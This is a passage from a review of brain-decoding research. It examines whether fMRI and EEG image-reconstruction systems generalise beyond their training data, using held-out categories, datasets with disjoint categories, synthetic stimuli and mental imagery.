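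Pretraining overlap could raise scores in two ways. CLIP might give unusually distinctive features to a picture it was trained on, making it easier to pick out from a list of candidates. A diffusion model might have memorised the picture and reproduce it when given only roughly correct features. Overlap can therefore make a small amount of decoded information produce a better result, although it provides no information about which photograph a person saw.

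Taking stimuli from the web to improve coverage can make this problem worse. LAION-fMRI, a new dataset presented in the Vision Sciences Society's *Scene Perception* session, takes most of its images from LAION-natural, which comes from the same collection used to train the open version of CLIP. The dataset also includes photographs the researchers took themselves.

### Why a close match does not prove copying

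An audit compares the test images with the training images without examining any system's output. When a test photograph has close matches in the training set, one system might recover only the photograph's category while another recovers its details, and the audit would give the same result for both.

Brain-Diffuser and MindEye were tested on images equally close to their training images, yet MindEye was far better at finding the right photograph. The similarity between training and test images cannot explain that difference by itself, although one system may have made better use of it than the other.

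A more informative analysis would check whether a system does better on the test images closest to its training images. *Many Brains, One Geometry* reports a related result, that retrieval accuracy varied widely among its 40 clusters and did not simply follow the number of pictures in each. But those are counts of validation pictures rather than training pictures, so they don't show how much familiarity helped.

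Even a strong link between closeness and accuracy would be hard to interpret, because photographs with many close matches are often simple and typical, such as an aeroplane against a clear sky, and these may be easier to decode whatever the training set contains. To separate the effects of familiarity and simplicity, researchers have to keep the test photographs the same and change the training set.

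## Does decoding survive when a category is removed from training?

When researchers remove every photograph of a category from the training data, most decoders seldom produce that category and often produce a related one instead. For example, a system trained without zebras usually described them as giraffes or horses. Its developers regard this as generalisation, but the critics would expect the same result from a system that classifies pictures into familiar categories.

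These experiments use a held-out-category split, which keeps the same test photographs but removes every training item from the category they show. The best control is an equally large training set that still includes the category.

### Removing one cluster at a time

Shirakawa and colleagues tested this on NSD. They sorted the photographs into 40 clusters by applying k-means to their map of CLIP text features. They then removed one cluster, such as skiing, trained the translator on the rest, and predicted the features of the test photographs that belonged to the removed cluster. They repeated this for every cluster, each time with a control of the same size.

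A prediction counted as correct if it was more similar to the average features of the right cluster than to those of any of the other 39 clusters, so chance was 2.5%. Accuracy dropped substantially for every cluster when its photographs were missing from training, often to 0%. On the map, the predictions tended to land in other clusters. Yet pairwise identification often stayed above chance, because a prediction in the wrong cluster can still be closer to its target than to most other test pictures.

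The team concluded that the translator works mainly as a classifier. Because the control had the same amount of training data, the experiment is good evidence that these translators depend on having the category in training. But a translator can score 0% on a missing category and still recover some information about it. Suppose an ordinary horse has the features (1, 0) and a zebra has (1, 1), where the second number stands for stripes. A translator trained without zebras might have learned about stripes from striped shirts, recover 40% of the zebra's stripes, and predict (1, 0.4). This prediction has a cosine similarity of 0.93 to the horse and 0.92 to the zebra, so it counts as a horse. If this happened for every zebra, accuracy would be 0%.

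Removing a cluster from training also did not remove every image of its category. A photograph of a family at a zoo with a giraffe in the background might belong to a cluster of people and stay in training. This should have made the test easier, so it can't explain why the translator failed.

### Competing with the training photographs

In a companion test, the same team kept all the categories in training but made the list of candidates harder. They checked whether the features that Brain-Diffuser's translator predicted for each test photograph were more similar to that photograph than to any of the 8,859 training photographs. With 8,860 candidates, chance was about 0.01%. The success rate was close to 0% for both kinds of CLIP features and moderate for features from the intermediate layers of VGG19, which iCNN uses.

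This is consistent with the retrieval results, in which MindEye picked the right photograph from 982 candidates more than 90% of the time, because the two tests used different systems, and Brain-Diffuser was already much worse than MindEye at retrieval. Retrieval among test photographs also leaves out the candidates most likely to be confused with the right answer.

Suppose one feature records the tilt of a giraffe's neck. The true photograph has a tilt of 30 degrees, two other giraffes in the test set have tilts of 5 and 60, and the translator predicts 24. The true photograph is the closest in the test set, so retrieval succeeds. If several hundred training giraffes are added to the candidates, some of them will probably have tilts between 19 and 29 degrees. Any one of these would be closer to the prediction than the true photograph, so retrieval would fail even though the prediction is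 just as accurate.

The translator's bias toward its training examples also makes the second test harder. A ridge prediction is a mixture of training features, so it tends to lie close to the training photographs that contribute most to it. The near-zero score reflects both this bias and the large number of similar candidates. Researchers could separate the two effects by replacing the training photographs among the candidates with 8,859 other COCO photographs that the translator was not trained on. If the score stayed near zero, the number of similar candidates would be enough to explain it. If the score rose, the bias would explain part of the failure.

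The VGG19 result shows that a decoder using the same scans can pass the test at least some of the time. It doesn't show that the VGG19 translator is less biased, because VGG19 features differ from CLIP features. Intermediate VGG19 layers respond to shapes and textures at particular positions, so two giraffe photographs with almost the same CLIP features may have quite different VGG19 features. The true photograph is then easier to identify because fewer other photographs have similar features.

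### Removing all the animals

A translator trained without zebras can still learn from similar animals, such as horses. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*, made this harder by removing whole families of categories. COCO sorts its 80 object labels into 12 families, including animals. For each family, the team went through one person's training data and removed every photograph that contained any member of the family, even in the background. They then tested on photographs that contained the family.

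The team repeated this for all 12 families, four NSD participants and three systems: Brain-Diffuser, MindEye2 and Brain-IT. They used an object detector to search the reconstructed images, rather than testing only the predicted features. One score counts how often the reconstruction contains the same object as the original, such as a zebra. A more lenient score accepts any object from the same family, such as any animal.

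| System | Training data | Same object | Same family | CLIP pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Diffuser | Family included | 33.0% | 58.4% | 91.7% |
| | Family removed | 7.3% | 18.9% | 82.5% |
| | Removed, synthetic scans added | 27.3% | 53.2% | 90.5% |
| MindEye2 | Family included | 44.3% | 66.2% | 93.0% |
| | Family removed | 9.6% | 24.2% | 83.5% |
| | Removed, synthetic scans added | 28.8% | 48.2% | 89.0% |
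| Brain-IT | Family included | 49.5% | 67.2% | 95.0% |
| | Family removed | 31.2% | 49.0% | 91.9% |
| | Removed, synthetic scans added | 38.6% | 56.5% | 93.5% |

When the object's family was removed from training, Brain-Diffuser and MindEye2 reproduced the right object only about a fifth as often as before. This supports the critics, who had predicted the problem for MindEye2 but had not tested it. Their prediction fits Brain-IT less well, since it kept 63% of its original score for the same object and 73% for the same family.

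Brain-IT's result is not strict zero-shot prediction, however, because the team removed the family only from the tested person's training data. Brain-IT and MindEye2 also trained on other people, whose data still included it. Brain-IT trains on everyone together, but MindEye2 trains on the other people first and then adapts to the new person, whose data contain no animals. This might explain why Brain-IT transferred more of what it learned from other brains, although the systems differ in many other ways. Brain-Diffuser trains on one person at a time, so it had no brain data for the removed family.

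Removing a family also shrinks the training set, possibly by a lot for a common family such as people, so some of the drop in performance may come from having less data. The team's attempt to recover the lost performance suggests that the missing content mattered more than the amount of data.

The repair used an encoder, a model that predicts a brain response from a photograph, trained without the missing family in the target person's data. The encoder predicted that person's responses to photographs of the family, and the photographs and predicted responses were added to the decoder's training set as synthetic pairs. This recovered 78% of the loss in the same-object score for Brain-Diffuser, 55% for MindEye2 and 40% for Brain-IT. These percentages somewhat overstate the repair, because synthetic pairs also improved most scores when no family was missing. The extra pairs repaired the loss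 only if they included photographs of the missing family, each matched with its own predicted response.

Output dimension collapse helps explain why this works. A ridge translator can only output mixtures of the features in its training data, and the synthetic pairs add animal features to that data. The encoder must still predict the brain responses well enough for the translator to find the right mixture.

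Even when Kim and colleagues removed the family from everyone's data, the encoder helped substantially if they built it on a network pretrained on images, but gave almost no benefit if it started with random weights. A person's responses to animals must therefore be partly predictable from responses to other things. This suggests that the scans contained useful information about the missing family and that the decoders failed because of how they were trained.

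The same problem can arise by accident when researchers have little data, because many categories may be nearly missing from the training set. In random sets of 225 training photographs, about the number used in tests with one hour of scanning, an average of 31.5 of COCO's 80 categories appeared in five photographs or fewer.

### CorText and the missing zebras

Bosch, Anthes and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-language fusion enables interactive neural readout and in-silico experimentation*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They cite the critique of NSD and respond with their own test of missing categories. Their system, CorText, answers questions about a brain scan in words instead of producing an image. It divides the surface of the brain into 100 regions, and a small network for each region turns that region's activity into a vector that a language model, Llama 3.1, can process together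 with the question. The team trained CorText on captions and on questions and answers about the photographs.

They then trained three more versions on data from the first NSD participant. One left out every photograph whose captions mentioned zebras, another surfing, and the third aeroplanes. The team chose these categories because they lie at the edge of a map of the captions, which should make them harder to predict from the rest.

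Given a scan for a photograph from the missing category, the versions usually described something similar. None of the 20 published captions for scans of zebra photographs mentions a zebra. Nine describe giraffes, four describe horses, and the rest describe other four-legged animals, such as sheep, cows and elephants. The version trained without surfers often described snowboarders or skiers. The one trained without aeroplanes described trains, boats and motorcycles, and it described a group of planes trailing smoke as people flying kites.

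Bosch and colleagues did not expect CorText to name the missing categories, because no training example paired those words with brain activity. They argue that the model recovered a broader category, such as four-legged animals, and often a suitable background. On a map of the captions, its descriptions lay close to human descriptions of the same photographs.

The team also asked each version to choose between "zebra", "airplane" and "surfer". Chance was 33.3% if the answer named one of the three. The versions failed to follow the instructions in 5.6% to 11.1% of trials. In the remaining trials, the team reports that the version trained without zebras and the one trained without surfers were always right about their missing category. The version trained without aeroplanes was right 58.3% of the time.

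The perfect score for surfers does not match the printed answers. Of 20 answers from the version trained without surfers, 15 name a surfer, three say that none of the options is present, one names a zebra and one names an aeroplane. The last two appear to be wrong answers that followed the instructions. Excluding the three "none" answers, the success rate in this sample is 15 out of 17, which is well above chance.

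A bigger problem is that a system could pass by elimination. If a scan looks unlike the training scans for surfers and aeroplanes, "zebra" is the only option left. To address this, the team trained another version without any of the three categories. They report that it also performed well, so elimination is unlikely to explain the whole result.

Even with that control, a system can choose correctly without recovering anything specific to zebras, because the three options are an animal, a vehicle and a person doing a sport. Llama learned from text that zebras resemble horses and live in grassland. If the brain data indicate only a horse in a field, "zebra" is clearly the best of the three answers.

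The removed categories may still have influenced training in small ways. The team removed photographs by searching their captions, so a photograph with a surfboard would have stayed in if its captions didn't mention the surfboard. The version trained without surfers produced one caption containing the word "surfboard", although Llama could have supplied it from its general vocabulary. CorText also compresses its vectors using a fixed summary of the words in the participant's training captions. The team made this summary before removing any categories, but leaving out a few words would probably have changed it very little.

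All these versions used data from one participant, so the experiment does not show how well the result holds for other people.

### Generalisation or classification?

The results from CorText and the cluster experiment are less contradictory than their conclusions suggest. In both, predictions for a category removed from training fell among the remaining categories. The critics' cluster test would score the 20 zebra captions at 0%, because every caption names another animal. Many of their translator's predictions might be correct if the only options were a zebra, a surfer and an aeroplane, for the same reason that pairwise identification stayed above chance.

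The forced-choice result is compatible with output dimension collapse. In the earlier example, a translator trained without stripes could output only the features of an ordinary horse, so a diffusion model would draw the wrong animal. A language model given the three options could correctly choose "zebra" from the same features. The system with the language model would score higher without extracting any more information from the brain.

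How much a decoder recovers also depends on which related categories remain in training. CorText could use its examples of horses and giraffes to describe zebras. When Kim and colleagues removed whole families of categories, such as all the animals, Brain-Diffuser and MindEye2 seldom produced anything from the right family. These results fit a decoder that can place a new category near similar ones from training but has trouble without them.

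A more revealing version of the CorText test would ask a system trained without zebras to choose between "zebra", "horse" and "giraffe". A system that recovered only a familiar animal would tend to choose one of the wrong answers. The printed captions are weak evidence that CorText might sometimes do better by recovering the stripes. One describes "Two black and white horses grazing in a field", and only two of the other 19 mention black and white, both to describe a black-and-white photograph.

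Decoding a close relative of the removed category, such as "horse" for a zebra, may still be useful to someone who wants a general description of what a person was looking at. Zero-shot category prediction, however, depends on recovering what distinguishes the new category from the old ones, and CorText provides little evidence that it can do this.

### Datasets with separate training and test categories

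Researchers do not need to remove categories if they use a dataset whose training and test categories already differ, such as Deeprecon or Generic Object Decoding (GOD). GOD is an older fMRI dataset with five participants, 1,200 training photographs and 50 test photographs from categories absent from training.

*Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (Bok, Waseda and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval on GOD and NSD, using the same kind of linear translator throughout and changing only the features it predicted. With standard CLIP features and a training method that rewards telling photographs apart, the translator found the right photograph among 50 candidates 29% of the time on GOD (chance was 2%), and among 982 candidates 20% of the time on NSD.

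The 29% and 20% are hard to compare because the candidate lists have different lengths. It helps a little to look at how often the right photograph ranked near the top of its list. On NSD, it was among the best 50 candidates, roughly the top 5%, in 88% of cases. On GOD, it was among the best five, the top 10%, in 71% of cases. Retrieval was therefore worse on GOD by this measure, even though each GOD candidate shows a different category and many NSD candidates look alike. GOD also has far fewer training photographs, so unfamiliar categories may not be the only reason.

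Replacing standard CLIP with versions trained to resist adversarial attacks (tiny changes to an image meant to fool a network) markedly improved results on GOD. With the best of these versions, the translator found the right GOD photograph 52% of the time. Part of the difficulty with unfamiliar categories therefore comes from the choice of features, which researchers can change without collecting more scans.

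The 52% success rate on new categories is not directly comparable with the 0% in the cluster experiment, because the tests allow different mistakes. All the candidates in the GOD test come from categories missing from training, so a prediction can be scored as correct even if it resembles a training category more than its true category. Bok and colleagues therefore show that a linear translator can distinguish new categories from one another, but not that it can distinguish a new category from similar categories in the training set.

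*Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* (Feng, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for finished pictures on Deeprecon. Its system, NeuroAdapter, feeds brain activity directly into a diffusion model without first predicting CLIP features. It generates several pictures from each scan and uses an encoder to choose the one whose predicted brain response best matches the real one. The team believes it was the first to evaluate a diffusion-based decoder on Deeprecon with numerical scores.

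On Deeprecon photographs from new categories, NeuroAdapter scored 80–82% on pairwise identification with CLIP features and 71–75% with Inception features, depending on the settings. On NSD, it scored about 91% on both. Feng and colleagues say that some Deeprecon reconstructions also reproduced visual details, such as the shape of a coin and the orientation of an instrument. The scores are well above chance, so the system recovered some information about the new photographs. But a simple baseline that picked an existing ImageNet picture scored about 80% (CLIP) and 75% (Inception) on NSD, which suggests that a system can score in this range and still make large errors. The new categories may not be the only cause of the drop from NSD, because the Deeprecon version also had far fewer training photographs and used data from 16 brain regions instead of 200.

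THINGS-EEG2 separates training and test categories on a larger scale. It contains electroencephalography (EEG) recordings of electrical activity at the scalp. According to *Versatile Framework with Semantic and Structural guidance for Image Reconstruction from Brain*, the training photographs cover 1,654 categories and the test photographs cover 200 others. Three existing systems scored between 64% and 67% on pairwise identification with CLIP features, much lower than recent scores on NSD. Unfamiliar categories alone can't explain the difference, because EEG also locates brain activity much less precisely than fMRI.

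The scores are also hard to interpret because of how the team reproduced those systems. The text features were too hard to predict directly from EEG, so the team classified each recording and gave the image generator the prompt "a picture of" followed by the category label. A test category could therefore appear in the prompt only if it was on the classifier's list of labels.

Comparing datasets with one decoder and one list of candidates avoids some of these differences. *Many Brains, One Geometry* trained a single system on eight fMRI datasets and measured how often the right picture was among its ten best guesses from a combined pool. Chance was 0.08%. The system reached 21.7% on NSD but only 5.6% on Deeprecon and 6.6% on BOLD5000, while its rates on GOD and THINGS were almost the same, at 8.6% and 8.7%. Unfamiliar categories could explain why the rates for GOD and Deeprecon were lower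 than for NSD, but not why the rate for THINGS was, because its test photographs share their categories with training photographs. Differences in the scans, the photographs and the amount of data must therefore matter too.

Training on all eight datasets also weakens the separation between training and test categories that GOD and Deeprecon were designed to provide. A category absent from Deeprecon's training photographs may appear in THINGS or another dataset, paired with other people's scans. The datasets share broad topics too, since most of the content clusters examined contained pictures from several datasets.

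In another experiment, they left one entire dataset out of the training data and gradually added others. The extra data improved retrieval on NSD by 92% relative to the starting point, but by only 12% on Deeprecon and 11% on GOD. One possible reason is that the other datasets contain images more similar to NSD's, such as the COCO photographs in BOLD5000. The amount and variety of training data increased together, so the experiment can't show which one helped.

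Separate categories can still be closely related. THINGS-EEG2 has 1,654 training categories, which probably include a close relative of most of its 200 test categories. The critics recommend training on varied material like this, and the variety makes success on a new category more plausible. Researchers could measure how much the relatives contribute by removing them in stages, starting with the most similar category and eventually removing the whole family, while keeping the training set the same size.

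## Does decoding survive unfamiliar kinds of images?

Decoders trained on photographs can recover some structure, such as the tilt of a black bar, from very different images, but they tend to turn the bar into part of an invented scene. They also do worse when a person imagines a picture instead of looking at it, though how much worse varies greatly between systems.

These tests depart further from the training data than removing a category does. Even if a system was trained without zebras, a photograph of one still has ground, sky and natural shading, like the training photographs. A black bar on a plain grey background has none of these, so it is a new kind of stimulus. An imagined picture may be familiar, but the brain activity is unlike that in training because the person is not looking at the picture.

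### Encoding models and decoding models

Much of the evidence on unfamiliar stimuli concerns encoding models, which predict brain activity from an image, whereas reconstruction systems are decoding models, which do the reverse. Encoding is easier in one respect, because the model starts from the complete image and does not have to recover details from a noisy scan. Even if an encoding model correctly predicts the brain's response to a spiral, a decoder might be unable to reconstruct the spiral.

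Gaps in the training photographs affect both kinds of model. Suppose *F* holds the features of the training photographs and *B* the brain responses to them. A ridge encoding model predicts the response to a new image with features **f** as

**b̂** = *B*<sup>⊤</sup>*F*(*F*<sup>⊤</sup>*F* + λ*I*)<sup>−1</sup>**f**

Any part of **f** at right angles to the features of every training photograph contributes zero to the prediction. In the earlier example, where no training photograph contained stripes, the encoding model would predict the same response to a zebra as to a plain horse. Output dimension collapse causes the same confusion in a decoder. An encoding model's failure on unfamiliar images therefore suggests that decoders may fail on them too, but it does not measure how badly.

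### The NSD participants look at spirals, words and noise

*A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* (Gifford, Cichy and colleagues, 2026) describes NSD-synthetic, a dataset collected when the eight NSD participants returned for one more session and viewed 284 new images. The paper cites Shirakawa and colleagues' finding that NSD's photographs have limited diversity. Thomas Naselaris and Kendrick Kay, who co-wrote the paper, also helped build NSD.

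The images include 112 striped patterns that form spirals, rings or pinwheels, 64 patches of coloured noise and 40 single words. Most of the rest are black-and-white noise or altered scenes, such as line drawings and scenes with very low contrast. Eight are ordinary greyscale scenes.

To check that the brain responses were also out-of-distribution, the team used multidimensional scaling, which places similar responses close together on a flat map. Responses from the new session formed a separate cluster, while those from two ordinary NSD sessions overlapped, which suggests the separation was more than the usual variation between sessions. But the new session also had different tasks and showed each image for two seconds instead of three, which could have changed the responses too. The ordinary scenes help rule this out as the main cause, because participants saw them with the new tasks and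 timing, yet the responses to them lay closer to those from NSD.

A model might also do badly on unfamiliar images because they produce weak responses. The team therefore estimated a noise ceiling, the share of the variation in responses that a perfect model could predict from the images. If *s* is the size of the signal relative to the noise, the ceiling for a single viewing is

*s*² / (*s*² + 1)

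Across visual cortex, *s* ranged from about 0.75 to 2 for the new images, which gives a ceiling of 36% to 80%, compared with about 20% to 60% for NSD's photographs. The new images therefore produced a clearer signal than the photographs, especially in early visual areas.

The team trained linear encoding models on NSD with features from AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. In both early and higher visual areas, the models predicted responses to the synthetic images less accurately than responses to unseen NSD photographs, even after the team divided the scores by the noise ceiling.

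Part of that gap came from another kind of overlap. NSD participants saw training and test photographs in the same sessions, so the brain responses to both can share incidental features, such as how alert the person was that day. When the team trained and tested on photographs from separate sessions, the average score fell by 6.5 percentage points, while the score on synthetic images fell by only 0.18 points. Auditing the pictures would not reveal this overlap, because it occurs in the brain recordings.

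### Differences that appear only on unfamiliar images

Gifford and colleagues also compared AlexNet with a vision transformer, a more modern type of network. On NSD photographs, AlexNet predicted early visual areas better and the transformer predicted higher ones better, with differences of up to 10 percentage points. On the synthetic images, the transformer predicted both better, by as much as 25 points.

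Two networks with the same architecture showed a similar pattern. ResNet50 had learned to label images, while MoCo had learned without labels to recognise altered versions of the same picture. On NSD, each was better in some visual areas, by up to 5 points. On the synthetic images, MoCo was better in both early and higher visual areas, by up to 10 points.

A researcher who tested only on NSD could therefore pick the model that generalises worse. But the reason for MoCo's advantage is uncertain. Gifford and colleagues point out that its training included grey and blurred pictures, which resemble the synthetic images more than ordinary colour photographs do. MoCo may have done better partly because the test images were closer to its training data.

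The team then tested whether the models did worst on the images farthest from NSD. For each of the eight image classes, they measured how far the responses lay from the NSD responses on the map. The vision transformer's accuracy fell with distance (rank correlation −0.36). It explained about 40% of the predictable variation for manipulated scenes, roughly as much as for ordinary photographs, but only 13% for spiral patterns.

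Distance was a better predictor in an identification test. The encoding model predicted the response to each of 64 candidate images, and the team ranked the candidates by how well these predictions matched the actual scan. The right image tended to rank lower when its class was farther from NSD (correlation 0.65). There were only eight classes, and they also differed in colour, contrast and complexity, so the correlation does not prove that distance caused the errors.

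The synthetic images mostly activate early visual areas, because they contain simple patterns rather than recognisable objects. The results therefore show more about how models handle edges, contrast and colour than about whether they could handle unfamiliar objects or complicated scenes.

### Bars, crosses and imagined scenes

*NSD-Imagery* tests decoders more directly. Kneeland, Scotti and colleagues (2025) scanned the same eight people who took part in NSD as they looked at pictures and as they imagined them. Six of the pictures were black bars and crosses on a grey background. The other six were more complex, and included five photographs from NSD's shared set and a painting of two sisters. The participants also formed mental images in response to six single words, such as "banana" and "stripes".

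Participants first memorised a letter for each picture or word. In a viewing trial, they saw the picture and its letter for three seconds. In an imagery trial, they saw only the letter and tried to imagine what it stood for. The decoders could not use the letter to identify the picture, because they had trained only on the original NSD scans and had never learned which letter went with which picture. Participants saw each picture 8 times and imagined it 16 times, so averaging removed more noise from the imagery scans.

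The team tested five existing methods on the four people who had completed every NSD session. They showed 500 online raters the original picture and two reconstructions from the same system, one of that picture and one of another picture of the same type, and asked which reconstruction matched the original. The table shows how often the raters chose correctly, with chance at 50%. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026), a review of imagery decoding, compiled these scores and added those for MIRAGE, a later system from Kneeland's group.

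| System | Shapes, seen | Shapes, imagined | Complex, seen | Complex, imagined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 80.8% | 73.9% | 87.7% | 83.2% |
| MindEye | 79.3% | 71.0% | 89.3% | 82.3% |
| MindEye2 | 75.5% | 50.2% | 90.6% | 64.8% |
| Brain-Diffuser | 71.8% | 68.2% | 88.5% | 82.7% |
| iCNN | 75.9% | 66.8% | 73.2% | 70.0% |
| Takagi and Nishimoto | 49.0% | 57.3% | 50.2% | 48.3% |

When participants looked at the shapes, every system except Takagi and Nishimoto's scored well above chance. The raters had to tell apart bars at different angles, so the reconstructions must have contained some information about orientation. Kneeland and colleagues say the results soften some of the recent criticism of decoders trained on NSD. They also describe the reconstructed shapes as having the right orientation but seemingly nonsensical content.

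This resembles what Shirakawa and colleagues saw when text-guided methods turned coloured shapes into photographic scenes, though the two teams judged the pictures by different standards. A landscape with a strong horizon may let a rater pick a horizontal bar over a vertical one, but it is a poor reconstruction of a bar. The scores also don't rule out output dimension collapse, because a translator can mix features of familiar landscapes when the bar is horizontal and of familiar towers when it is vertical, without predicting a plain bar.

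Most systems scored 7 to 17 points lower on seen shapes than on seen complex pictures. Some of this difference may arise because two bars are harder to tell apart than, say, a surfer and a plate of food. However, iCNN scored slightly higher on the shapes, so they are not harder for every method. This fits the earlier Deeprecon results.

Takagi and Nishimoto's method stayed near chance even when participants looked at the complex pictures, most of which came from NSD. Unfamiliar images cannot explain that failure, so the method's scores are not useful evidence about shapes or imagery.

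### Do linear translators transfer better?

Kneeland and colleagues conclude that a method's performance on imagined pictures is largely independent of its performance on seen ones. They report that simple linear translators and systems that predict several kinds of features transferred better to imagery, while complex architectures tended to overfit the viewing data. Scotti, a co-author, led the development of both MindEye and MindEye2, so the result does not come from a rival group.

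MindEye2 is the clearest case, with the best score on seen complex pictures but chance performance on imagined shapes. Leaving out Takagi and Nishimoto's method, Zhang and colleagues report overall drops from seen to imagined pictures ranging from 5.9 points for MIRAGE to 26.1 for MindEye2. But the overall imagery scores include the six words, which have no matching viewing score.

Averaging the shape and complex scores in the table gives a fairer comparison, because participants both saw and imagined those twelve pictures. Scores then drop from seen to imagined pictures by about 5 points for Brain-Diffuser, 6 for MIRAGE and iCNN, 8 for MindEye and 26 for MindEye2. MindEye scores slightly higher than Brain-Diffuser on imagined pictures (76.6% against 75.5%), whereas it is slightly behind in the published overall scores. Apart from MindEye2, the systems keep nearly the same order for imagined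 pictures as for seen ones, so the claim that performance on the two is decoupled depends heavily on that one system.

There is also limited evidence that linearity is the reason. MindEye's translator is a very large neural network, yet its performance fell only a little more than that of the linear systems. MindEye2 differs from Brain-Diffuser in its features, its generator and its training on other people, as well as in the complexity of its translator. MIRAGE supports the team's conclusion because it combines ridge regression with text and image features and has the best scores on imagined pictures, but the team designed it after seeing how other systems did on this benchmark. A cleaner test would change only the translator.

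There is a good reason to expect linear translators to cope with weaker brain activity. Suppose imagining a picture produces the same pattern as seeing it, but at a fraction *a* of the strength. With **x** for the response to the seen picture and **x̄** for the average training response, a centred linear translator predicts

**ŷ** = **ȳ** + *a* *W*<sup>⊤</sup>(**x** − **x̄**)

If *a* is one half, the prediction moves half as far from the average, in the same direction. With a nonlinear network, however, a weaker input can change the direction of the output as well as its size.

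This is compatible with the criticism of linear translators. Output dimension collapse limits the features a translator can produce, while imagery changes the brain activity it receives. Most of the complex pictures in NSD-Imagery were of familiar kinds, so a translator could do well on them without producing unfamiliar features. A linear translator can therefore be more reliable on imagined scenes and still be unable to reconstruct a new kind of image. MindEye2's result also fits Shirakawa and colleagues' suspicion that flexible networks generalise worse than linear ones, though MindEye's result supports it less strongly.

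### Weaker signals or a different code

Even a perfect decoder would lose some accuracy on imagined pictures, because imagery produces weaker and less detailed activity than vision. A lower score may therefore not mean that the decoder failed to generalise. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this explanation from a second possibility, that the brain represents an imagined picture with a different pattern from the one for a seen picture.

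One way to separate the two is to train one decoder on imagery and another on vision, then test both on imagery. If the loss comes only from a weak signal, both decoders should do about equally well. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Reddy and colleagues in which classifiers had to recognise four kinds of object, with chance at 25%. Accuracy was 67% when both training and testing used vision, and 50% when both used imagery. Training on one and testing on the other gave 47% and 52%. Switching between vision and imagery therefore reduced accuracy little beyond the loss due to imagery itself, which suggests that the patterns for object categories are similar in both.

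In early visual areas, however, which are arranged like a map of the visual field, decoding worked only when both training and testing used vision. Position and layout may therefore transfer less well than category. The NSD-Imagery reconstructions are consistent with this. By Zhang and colleagues' calculation, MIRAGE kept 83% of its above-chance score from human raters when participants imagined the pictures instead of viewing them, but only 47% of its pixel correlation.

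Other evidence suggests that a weak signal is not the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of people with aphantasia, who cannot form voluntary mental images. Researchers could use activity in these participants' primary visual cortex to decode what they were trying to imagine, so the signal was usable, but its pattern did not match the one for seen pictures.

A decoder does not always reconstruct imagined images better when they are of a kind it trained on. In the 2019 Deeprecon study, raters matched reconstructions of the artificial shapes to the correct shape 91.0% of the time when participants saw the shapes and 83.2% when participants imagined them. Reconstructions of imagined photographs were poor, although the system had trained on photographs.

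Training on imagery might help if decoders struggle mainly because the brain encodes imagined scenes differently from seen ones. In *AVID*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected about 67 hours of scans from nine people who listened to spoken descriptions with their eyes closed and imagined the scenes. They trained four existing systems on these data, including MindEye and MindEye2. The results remained limited, although the best reconstructions preserved recognisable content from the descriptions.

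However, the systems tested on AVID received unusual input. Early visual cortex supplied only about 5% of the measurement points, so the reconstructions would probably have lacked detail whatever the training data. Researchers also cannot know exactly what a participant pictured on hearing a description. AVID also has some of the same overlap as NSD. Its descriptions of natural scenes come from a Mandarin version of COCO, and although each description is in only the training set or the test set, related scenes can appear in both.

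### A dataset built for variety

Zerbe, Roth and colleagues (2026) built LAION-fMRI to supply more varied training images and harder tests. They cite strong overlap between training and test images in existing datasets as one reason. Five people viewed 25,844 different images over 165 sessions, and saw each image between 4 and 12 times. Most of the images are web photographs from LAION-natural, but the team added an out-of-distribution set with abstract shapes, visual illusions and their own photographs.

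The first scores by split come from *LAION-fMRI benchmark* (KartikP, 2026), a proposed addition to Brain-Score, a public platform that compares models of vision with brain data. The proposal lists a split called "tau", a combined OOD split, nine splits for particular kinds of OOD image, and five based on clusters of images, but it gives scores only for tau and the combined OOD split. These encoding scores measure how well a network's features predict brain responses, not how well the images can be reconstructed.

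Each score in the table is a correlation between predicted and actual responses, adjusted for the noise ceiling and averaged over four trained networks. The shared pool contains 1,492 images that all five people saw, and each person's individual pool adds 4,712 images that only that person saw. V1, V2 and V4 are early to intermediate visual areas, and IT is a higher area that responds to objects.

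| Brain area | Shared, tau | Shared, OOD | Individual, tau | Individual, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| V2 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| V4 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| IT | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.11 | incomplete |

OOD scores are lower in three of the four areas for the shared pool, but higher in V4. For the individual pools, they are higher in V1, V2 and V4. Unfamiliar images are not always harder to predict, at least by this measure.

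One possible explanation is that the OOD images produce a wider range of responses. If *v* is the variance of a model's predictions and *e* the variance of its errors, and the two are independent, the correlation is

√[*v* / (*v* + *e*)]

When *v* and *e* are equal, this is 0.71. If a more varied set of images makes *v* four times as large while the errors stay the same size, it rises to 0.89. Abstract shapes could have this effect in early visual areas if they differ strongly in contrast or position. Adjusting for the noise ceiling would not remove this effect, because the ceiling accounts for noise in the scans but not for the model's errors.

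The comparison also depends on how the tau split works, which KartikP does not explain. If the split already separates test images from similar training images, tau is also a hard test, and a higher OOD score would be less surprising.

The scores are also provisional because they are lower for the individual pools than for the shared one, even though the individual pools have more training images, which would normally help. The fit could be the problem. The first version used the same ridge penalty for every model, and KartikP later changed the default to a penalty chosen by testing 21 values.

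More results should follow from a project that asks teams to use LAION-fMRI to repeat published findings and test whether they generalise. The reports are due by February 15, 2027, according to Gifford's announcement, *Re: vision*.

### Attention and unfair demands

People may also pay a different kind of attention to unusual images. In half of the NSD-synthetic runs, participants watched for changes in the brightness of a small dot, which could have drawn attention away from the picture. In the other half, they judged whether each picture was the same as the one before. Gifford and colleagues combined the data from both tasks. The high noise ceiling shows that the pictures still produced reliable responses, but these may have differed from the responses people would have had during NSD's memory task. Because participants saw every image under both tasks, researchers can check how much attention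 matters by analysing the tasks separately.

Some tests require abilities that a model could not have learned from its training data. NSD's photographs filled a square 8.4 degrees wide, reaching 4.2 degrees to either side of the centre of vision. Sixteen of the synthetic images show a word 6 degrees from the centre, beyond the edge of any NSD photograph. Gifford and colleagues warn that models trained on NSD may do badly on these images because of where the words appear. Such a failure would reveal little about whether the model could handle written words.

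Shirakawa and colleagues found that a reconstruction system's generator may also fail to reproduce an unfamiliar image, even when given the image's true features.

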